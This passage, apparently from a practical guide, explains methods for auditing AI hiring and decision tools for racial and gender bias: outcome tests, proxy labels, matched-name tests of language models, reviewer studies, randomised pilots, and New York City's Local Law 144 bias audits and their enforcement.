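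Gaebler and Goel propose combining the outcome test with selection rates. They prove that a group with both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate faced a higher cut-off, provided that one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of success increases. This condition usually holds when both groups are about equally hard to judge. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

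The combined test is inconclusive for the hypothetical employer because group B has both a lower selection rate and a lower success rate. The test would be of little use here anyway, because the tool already uses the same cut-off for everyone.

Lenders can compare profits instead of repayment rates. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, every group should be about equally profitable, even if some groups default more. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 loans from an American online platform. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women paid too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers got relatively cheap credit.

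An unbiased lender might produce such profit gaps if it wanted extra profit from riskier customers, but here the riskier groups were less profitable. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same data. This model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but break fair-lending law. The study had to infer race and gender from names, and its profit figures can't show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone.

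### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Even when an organisation has recorded an outcome for everyone, it may be only a proxy label, which stands in for the outcome that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much harm a plausible proxy can do. The study examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it, without using race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

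The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

A test against costs would not have shown the algorithm to be biased, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

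This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach, and that distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices may have contributed. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome.

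| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients and identified more illness, but it identified fewer patients with high costs. Human review had corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

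The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The new label may still be biased. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their conditions will go undiagnosed, and a count of diagnoses will understate their needs too. The study also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

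Checking several labels doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for finding the least biased label and a test of that method on the same problem with 1,024 patient records.

The hypothetical employer should ask its vendor what the screening tool learned to predict. If the tool learned to predict supervisors' ratings of past staff, the employer can't detect bias in those ratings by checking the tool against them. It needs a second measure, such as whether people passed their training or how long they stayed. Some of this data is already in personnel files, but the employer would have to monitor staff more closely to gather more.

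## Controlled tests with matched inputs

An employer can also test its tool without knowing any applicant's group or who was qualified. In a matched-input test, the employer gives the tool two copies of the same application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. The employer chooses the signal, so it doesn't have to ask for or estimate anyone's race. Both copies list the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain a difference in the results.

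### From job advertisements to language models

Researchers tested employers this way before they tested AI systems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A White name raised the callback rate by as much as eight extra years of experience did.

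"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" took the names for its résumés from Massachusetts birth certificates. The researchers then asked 30 people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black babies but which many people didn't recognise as Black names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't send one employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer might have noticed. They could only compare averages across many employers. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so its user can submit the same application under two names and compare the two results directly.

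### Running the test

The hypothetical employer should start from its real applications. A name can change a decision only if the application is fairly close to the cut-off, and a set of invented résumés might contain too many or too few such applications. The employer makes two copies of each of its 1,000 applications, giving one a name typical of group A and the other a name typical of group B. It draws each name at random from a list of perhaps 20 for that group.

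Everything else should match live use, including the prompt, job description, model settings and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company description to a bare prompt could create a gap. Gao and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models they tested and asked every model for a one-word answer. That made 14 models easy to compare, but an employer whose tool reasons before scoring should leave the reasoning on.

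Suppose the tool gives these results:

| | B copy advanced | B copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A copy advanced | 230 | 50 |
| A copy rejected | 30 | 690 |

Only the 80 pairs with different results say anything about the gap:

gap = (50 − 30) ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √(50 + 30 − 20²/1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.9 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points in favour of A names. According to McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used, 80 such pairs would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 about 3% of the time if names made no difference. Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the employer had put A names on 1,000 applications and B names on a different 1,000, the standard error would have been about 2 points.

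Language models can give different answers to the same input. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in their *Supplemental Material* that ratings of the same applicant varied by around 0.5 points on a five-point scale in preliminary runs for the audit described below. The employer should therefore submit some identical copies twice. If 60 in 1,000 decisions change between identical copies, most of the 80 differences are probably due to chance. Chance changes should fall about equally in both directions, so they don't create the 2-point gap, but the employer can't tell which of the 50 applicants would have lost an interview because of a name. Running each copy five times and comparing the share of runs in which it advances gives a steadier answer. At Anzenberg and colleagues' highest estimated price, those 10,000 runs would cost $210. The employer should still calculate the interval using a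 sample size of 1,000, because rerunning an application doesn't add an applicant.

Other swaps help to interpret the result. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, also swaps names within the same group, and replaces "dedicated" with "committed" and a name with a nonsense word. If switching to "committed" changes as many decisions as switching to a new name, the tool is unstable, and the employer should look mainly at whether the changes favour one group.

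A model can have a small average gap and still change many individual decisions. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3 points, but its answers differed within 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The employer should also vary race and sex together. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, summarised by its researchers in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

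### An audit with real teaching applications

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to get 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes.

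The researchers changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, then wrote a summary and rated the candidate from 1 to 5. As a check, the researchers asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

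The eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers 11 models and suggests that developers' efforts to correct bias after initial training may have caused these differences. Its supplement equates these to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest at the highest cut-offs.

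The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. These results are more consistent than those of Karvonen and Marks, but the researchers ran the checks only on GPT-3.5 and never asked it to select just the top few candidates.

### Auditing one decision at a time

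A recruiter can't tell from an average gap which rejected applicants to reconsider. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes running a matched test on every decision. The method scores each applicant as usual, then again with their protected characteristics, and close proxies for those characteristics, changed to match the favoured group. If the decision changes, a person reviews it.

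Barach tried this on two public datasets, using simple statistical models trained for the purpose. One dataset contains census records, with a high income standing in for a successful application, and the other contains COMPAS scores of criminal defendants. In the census data, the swap changed 8.0% of decisions. It turned rejections into acceptances in 0.9% of all decisions and acceptances into rejections in 7.1%. The larger figure is odd because the swap is supposed to give everyone the most favoured group's characteristics.

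Given one altered and one unaltered decision, ranking them by the size of the change in score put the altered one higher 96% of the time, compared with 67% for a method that used only group membership. This high accuracy is partly to be expected, because the same swap defines which decisions count as altered. More usefully, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes found 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% when reviewers went by group membership.

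Reversing all the altered decisions raised the impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45 for sex and from 0.39 to 0.58 for race, both still far below four-fifths. Education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate qualifications, also differed between groups.

Barach also found that a threshold for flagging decisions transferred poorly to data other than that used to set it, and recommends setting it again for each deployment. The paper mentions this in one clause and gives no figures, so the finding adds only a little to the case for local testing. An employer that uses this method with a language model should also repeat each run before telling anyone that they lost an interview because of their group.

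### What else a name changes

The test assumes that a new name changes only the perceived race or sex. But names can also suggest class, age, religion or nationality. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely suggests only one attribute.

In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a matched test for AI agents, four models rated 30 names without any other information. All four identified the intended race every time, but two rated the Black names as the least familiar, at 2.4 and 2.9 on a five-point scale. A tool that scores these names lower might therefore be reacting to rarity or presumed poverty rather than to race.

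Bertrand and Mullainathan addressed this objection by comparing callback rates for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name. They found little relationship, which is some evidence against the class explanation for employers in Boston and Chicago, but a language model may respond to class differently.

The objection matters less to an employer than to a researcher. If the tool penalises names that are common in group B because they are associated with poverty, people in group B still lose interviews for a reason unrelated to the job. The objection does limit what the employer can conclude about applicants from group B whose names don't have those associations.

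Testing with several signals partly addresses this problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. The employer could repeat its test with pronouns or membership of a student society, and report each result separately. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided memberships because they thought these might convey even more information besides race.

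A careless swap can also produce an implausible applicant. If the employer puts a man's name on the résumé of someone who attended a women's college, the tool may react to the contradiction. Raman and colleagues cite "Norwegian salmon", a well-known example from a test of stereotypes, in which swapping words confused nationality with race. Someone should read a sample of the altered résumés before the test starts.

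Some characteristics are very hard to swap. If the employer changes an applicant's age from 28 to 58, it must either leave a 30-year gap in the work history or add experience that the other copy lacks. Disability may appear on a résumé only as a career gap or a request for adjustments. Gaebler and colleagues left out non-binary candidates because names alone don't signal that identity well. For these groups the employer has to rely more on decision records and reading individual cases.

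The most serious limitation is that the test cannot detect bias caused by details that are the same in both copies. If the tool penalises career gaps, both copies lose the same number of points and the test finds nothing, although the penalty affects more women than men. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a tool that deletes names before scoring would always pass a name test. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the teaching applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately. Anzenberg and colleagues also hid names, yet eight of the nine general models they tested had a racial impact ratio below 0.80. Differences in qualifications may explain some of those ratios, but a name test could not have detected any of these disparities.

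### When the two kinds of test disagree

A matched test isolates the effect of one signal, whereas a comparison of groups in decision records involves different people and so includes every difference between the groups' applications. The two results can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

| Decision records | Matched copies | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap in the same direction | The tool reacts to the signal, which probably causes part of the gap | Remove the signal or change the tool, then test both ways again |
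| Gap | No gap | The gap comes from qualifications or from details the copies share | Check whether the job needs what the tool rewards |
| No gap | Gap | Something offsets the effect, such as better-qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group | Treat the reaction to the signal as a fault |
| No gap | No gap | No sign of bias for these groups at this cut-off | Check that both samples were large enough, then test other groups |

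The hypothetical employer is in the first row, but its two gaps are very different sizes. If the 2-point effect applies equally to group B's own 400 applications, names account for about 8 of the 28 missing places in the decision records. Deleting names would leave most of the gap in place. The earlier calculation attributed 12 of the 28 to poorer recognition of qualified applicants, so the tool may also be reacting to something else in B's applications, such as writing style. The estimates of 8 and 12 are both too uncertain for the employer to be sure.

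The gap in real applications and the gap in a matched test can even point in opposite directions. With GPT-3.5 and a cut-off of 4, Gaebler and colleagues found that White teachers' real applications passed more often than those of Black and Hispanic teachers. In the matched test, the same model gave higher ratings to the copies with minority identities. An employer shouldn't treat two such gaps as offsetting each other, because some White applicants may be losing interviews over their names while some minority applicants may be losing them over a requirement the job doesn't need.

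### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot's answers have no cut-off, so the tester has to choose what to compare. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice involving a named person, for example on negotiating to buy a car. Across 42 prompt templates and several models, the advice was systematically less advantageous for names associated with racial minorities and women, and least advantageous for names associated with Black women. Giving the model a relevant number counteracted the bias. According to the later version of the paper, adding descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the bias.

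A company could send its customer service chatbot the same complaints under different names and compare how often it gives a refund, how much compensation it offers, and how often it transfers the customer to a human. People who don't know which name went with which answer can rate the tone of the answers. The test should also vary how customers write, since many never give a name and models can react to dialect alone. In a long conversation, the customer's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer, so two conversations that start with the same complaint soon diverge. The company can script the customer's messages in advance, or have another model play the customer under fixed instructions and run many conversations for each name.

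An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as searching for candidates, reading their files and sending invitations. A small gap at each step can become a larger one by the end. If an agent keeps 99% of candidates from group A and 98% of equally qualified candidates from group B at each of five steps, about 95% of group A and 90% of group B will remain. The tester should run the whole task many times from the same starting point and compare the final results. The tester can then use the agent's logs to find where the gap opened, for instance if the agent read fewer documents about group B. The tests should run on a copy of the system that can't email real people or change real records.

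### People who review the advice

At the hypothetical employer, a recruiter makes the final choice from the applications that the tool advances. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased recommendations. In the study, 528 Americans recruited online screened candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were White, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose and catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

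Participants did one round without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on three real models. After exclusions they had 1,526 rounds. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White men | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
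| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White men | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor often followed them, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

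The experiment probably exaggerates how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four qualified men were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate, and the participants didn't have to work with the person they picked. But recruiters also work quickly, and many applicants near a cut-off are about equally good. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review. If reviewers copy the tool, that review protects applicants much less than it seems to.

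*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched CVs manually produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. This suggests that recruiters should form their own opinion before they see an AI's score.

The employer can test its own recruiters by showing each of them only one copy of an application, chosen at random, and comparing the average results for the two copies, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. It can also hide the tool's score on a random half of the applications to find out how much the score changes recruiters' choices.

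### Randomised pilots

A randomised pilot tests the whole process with real applicants. The employer randomly sends half of its applications through the tool and the other half straight to a recruiter, then compares the gap between groups in each half. Because the split is random, the applicants should be similar in both halves, so any systematic difference between the two gaps comes from the tool and how people use it. A pilot includes the effects of legitimate-looking details, which a matched test holds constant. It also shows whether the tool is better or worse than what the employer would otherwise do, which cannot be learned from matched copies or the tool's past decisions.

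A pilot can also measure the quality of the choices. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments on AI-assisted recruitment in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. A tool could produce such a gain and still widen the gap between groups, so a pilot should report both the quality of the choices and the gap.

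The main difficulty is getting enough applications. With 1,000 applications, each half of the hypothetical employer's pilot would have about 300 from group A and 200 from group B, and the difference between the two halves' gaps would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. To reliably detect the tool widening the gap by 4 points, the employer would need about 16,000 applications. A large retailer could manage that, but a small firm would have to rely mostly on matched tests.

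Recruiters who handle both halves may also carry habits from one to the other. The employer can avoid this by randomising whole vacancies or branches, but applicants to the same vacancy have a lot in common, so this design would need even more applications.

A pilot also exposes real people to a tool that may be biased. The employer should run the matched tests first, and then let the tool score live applications for a while without showing anyone the scores. If a large gap appears at that stage, nobody has lost an interview because of it. Before the pilot begins, the employer also needs to write a rule for when to stop it.

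## What a bias audit can and cannot show

So far the hypothetical employer has tested its own system. A rejected applicant or a regulator has little reason to trust the results, and the employer's staff may have avoided the most awkward comparisons. An audit should give other people a better reason to believe the findings, but "audit" can mean very different kinds of work. Gaebler and colleagues note that laws requiring AI audits often leave the term vague, and *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls the field "muddled and imprecise".

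A test is a single measurement, such as the comparison of 30% with 23%. In an impact assessment, the organisation writes down whom a system could harm, how badly, and what it will do about it. In an audit, someone compares a system, or the way an organisation runs it, with stated criteria and documents the evidence. A certificate states that the system met some criteria on a certain date, but someone who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the criteria were strict.

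These activities often overlap. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with New York City's hiring law. Some prepared companies' data for an audit, and others did the calculations and wrote the report. Some also advised clients on reducing a gap, and a few certified that another firm had done its audit properly. An employer that buys "an audit" should find out which of these services it is paying for.

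### Who does the audit

| Type of audit | Access | Independence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, by the deployer's own staff | Records, prompts, cut-offs and recruiters, but often not the vendor's model | Weak | Where a gap arises and whether a change reduced it, though outsiders must take the answer on trust |
| Commissioned, by a firm that the deployer or vendor pays | Whatever the client and vendor hand over | Partial, since the auditor may want more work from the client | Whether the system met the agreed criteria on the data supplied |
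| Adversarial, by researchers or journalists who don't need the company's approval | Public records, leaks, and any system they can use themselves | Strong | That a particular problem exists, but rarely that a system has no problems |

Groves and colleagues cite earlier research finding that independent third parties tend to produce better audits than internal teams or contracted assessors. But independent auditors are limited by what they can access. Gaebler and colleagues needed a public records request to get the teaching applications they studied, and they couldn't see how any particular school district would use a model's scores. The researchers who found bias in the American health algorithm needed a hospital's patient records.

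Outside auditors may also take legal risks. Groves and colleagues warn that American anti-hacking law is unclear about some methods of collecting data, such as automatically copying pages from a website against its terms of use. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists obstacles that auditors often meet, including restricted data access and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor and which fairness measure to use.

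The hypothetical employer could combine the first two types. Its own staff know that the applications came from two branches, which an outsider might miss. An outside firm could recalculate everything from the raw records instead of relying on the employer's summary.

### An audit against fixed criteria

A commissioned audit usually works like an inspection against a checklist. For the hypothetical employer, the steps might be:

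1. The auditor writes the criteria, such as "the employer has calculated selection rates for every group within the past year" and "recruiters can advance an application that the tool rejected".
2. The auditor and employer agree which tool, version, job and period the audit covers.
3. The employer submits evidence for each criterion.
4. The auditor checks the evidence by recalculating the rates, watching the tool run and interviewing recruiters.
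5. The auditor marks each criterion as met, not met or impossible to verify.
6. The auditor issues a written opinion that states the criteria and any limits on access.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, applies this kind of audit to New York City's law. The auditors took their criteria partly from the law and partly from their own experience of testing systems and assessing ethical risk, because they think calculations alone can't capture the effects of bias. Their approach gives a fuller picture than the legal minimum, but it also means that two competent auditors could apply different criteria under the same law.

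The wording of a criterion determines whether it tests the process or the result. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.40 can meet the criterion "The employer has calculated its impact ratio," which concerns only process, but would fail "The impact ratio is at least 0.80," which concerns the result. New York City's law has only process requirements.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor calculates the rates and impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which gives up to 23 groups. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations leave out because their sex or race is unknown.

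Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, an auditor isn't independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence, and the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that they don't need its approval.

The data should normally come from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on data from several employers if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city hasn't defined "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from. The guidance forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex, so an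 employer can't fill gaps in its records by estimating race from surnames and addresses.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit and the source of the data. For each group, it also gives the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool, and give job candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

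The audit has no pass mark, and according to the guidance, the law doesn't require an employer to act on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The hypothetical employer could publish its ratio of 0.77 and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A compliant audit therefore shows that somebody calculated certain ratios from some data, not that the tool is fair or lawful.

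### Gaps that the median misses

The city's scoring rate, the share of a group above the median, can hide a gap at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose the hypothetical employer's scores look like this:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the employer's cut-off | 180 | 92 |
| Between the median and the cut-off | 120 | 108 |
| Below the median | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

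Exactly half of each group scores above the median, so the published impact ratio would be 1.00. But the employer advances only people who score above its cut-off, where the ratio is 0.77. The published figure is correct for the median, which the employer never uses to decide who advances.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples of this problem. In one, both groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, but the second group's scores are more spread out. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, the ratio at the median is 1.00, yet a cut-off of 60 would select 5% of the first group and 24% of the second. A cut-off of 40 would reverse the advantage, selecting 95% of the first group and 76% of the second.

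They also examined 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. For each of the ten models the company had trained, they compared groups by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, using the median instead of the actual cut-off changed whether some group's ratio was below 0.8. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 at the actual cut-off but not at the median.

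Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a firm that sells audits, but anyone can check their argument with arithmetic. They suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Either measure would help a vendor whose customers use different cut-offs. An employer that knows its own cut-off can calculate the ratio at that cut-off.

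### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the documents the law requires, as a job seeker might. They checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified what the students found. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

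These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs because a recruiter gives the score no more weight than other factors. An employer may also have sent its notice by email, or posted its audit where nobody could find it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem the researchers call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

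Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers could choose whether to publish, so unpublished results may be worse. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the *Null Compliance* study had taken down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. The researchers couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

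*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is more consistent with the earlier result than it seems, because each audit can contain 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they occurred at random, about 42% of audits with all 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

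The quality of the audits is more worrying than the ratios they report. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treats real people. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula.

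Most audits (83%) also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how this can affect the results, suppose another 100 people had applied to the hypothetical employer without stating their group. If all 100 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, B's selection rate would be 92 out of 500, or 18.4%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 192 out of 500, or 38.4%. With group A's rate still at 30%, B's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.28.

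Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this calculation makes an extreme assumption about which groups the people with missing data belonged to. When they assumed instead that these people belonged to the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

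In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

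*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. City staff had made little use of their formal investigation procedures or of the technical experts in another city department. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

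Nobody had yet fully investigated the 17 potential violations. The review also covered only companies that were visibly trying to comply, because researchers had identified the 32 companies from audits those companies had posted. It therefore can't show how many others should have published an audit and didn't.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the complaints system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't reach the right office and applicants may not know that a tool scored them.

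The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve its reviews and track annual audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) identifies algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect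 employees. An employer that relies on weak enforcement is taking a bigger risk than in 2024, although new staff and priorities don't prove that the city's reviews have become more accurate.

### Pooled data

A vendor can combine data from many customers into one audit that all of them post. The guidance doesn't require the customers to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose the hypothetical employer adds its 1,000 applications to 9,000 from other customers, whose selection rates are 30% for group A and 29% for group B.

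| Data | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 180 of 600 (30%) | 92 of 400 (23%) | 0.77 |
| Other customers | 1,620 of 5,400 (30%) | 1,044 of 3,600 (29%) | 0.97 |
| Pooled | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 1,136 of 4,000 (28.4%) | 0.95 |

The employer could post the ratio of 0.95 even though its own is 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. They also found reports from different employers that shared many identical results with no explanation, which they call "silent duplicates".

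Pooling does help when an employer has little data. A small employer may have only three or four applicants in some groups, and a new customer has no records. Pooled data can reveal a fault in the tool that no single employer could detect. An auditor could keep this advantage by reporting the employer's own figures beside the pooled ones, with a confidence interval for each.

### Discretion, payment and the fear of finding a problem

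The law's scope depends on how much weight an employer gives the score, so two employers can use the same tool and have different legal duties. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying helped to narrow that scope. Civil society groups had wanted the law to apply regardless of how much the tool assists a decision. Some limit of this kind is defensible, since a score that hardly affects anyone does little harm. But each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see its reasoning. Requiring employers that consider themselves exempt to publish a short explanation would at least let applicants and regulators challenge it.

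Auditors also depend financially on the companies they audit. The city's independence rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in a client but allows them to charge it a fee. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with, and some found advisory work more lucrative than audits. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same employer, on the theory that a separate department was independent.

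Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and a public board oversees them. Bias auditors have no equivalent restrictions or oversight. One interviewee argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. That may be true, but working closely with a client also makes it harder to publish an unfavorable result.

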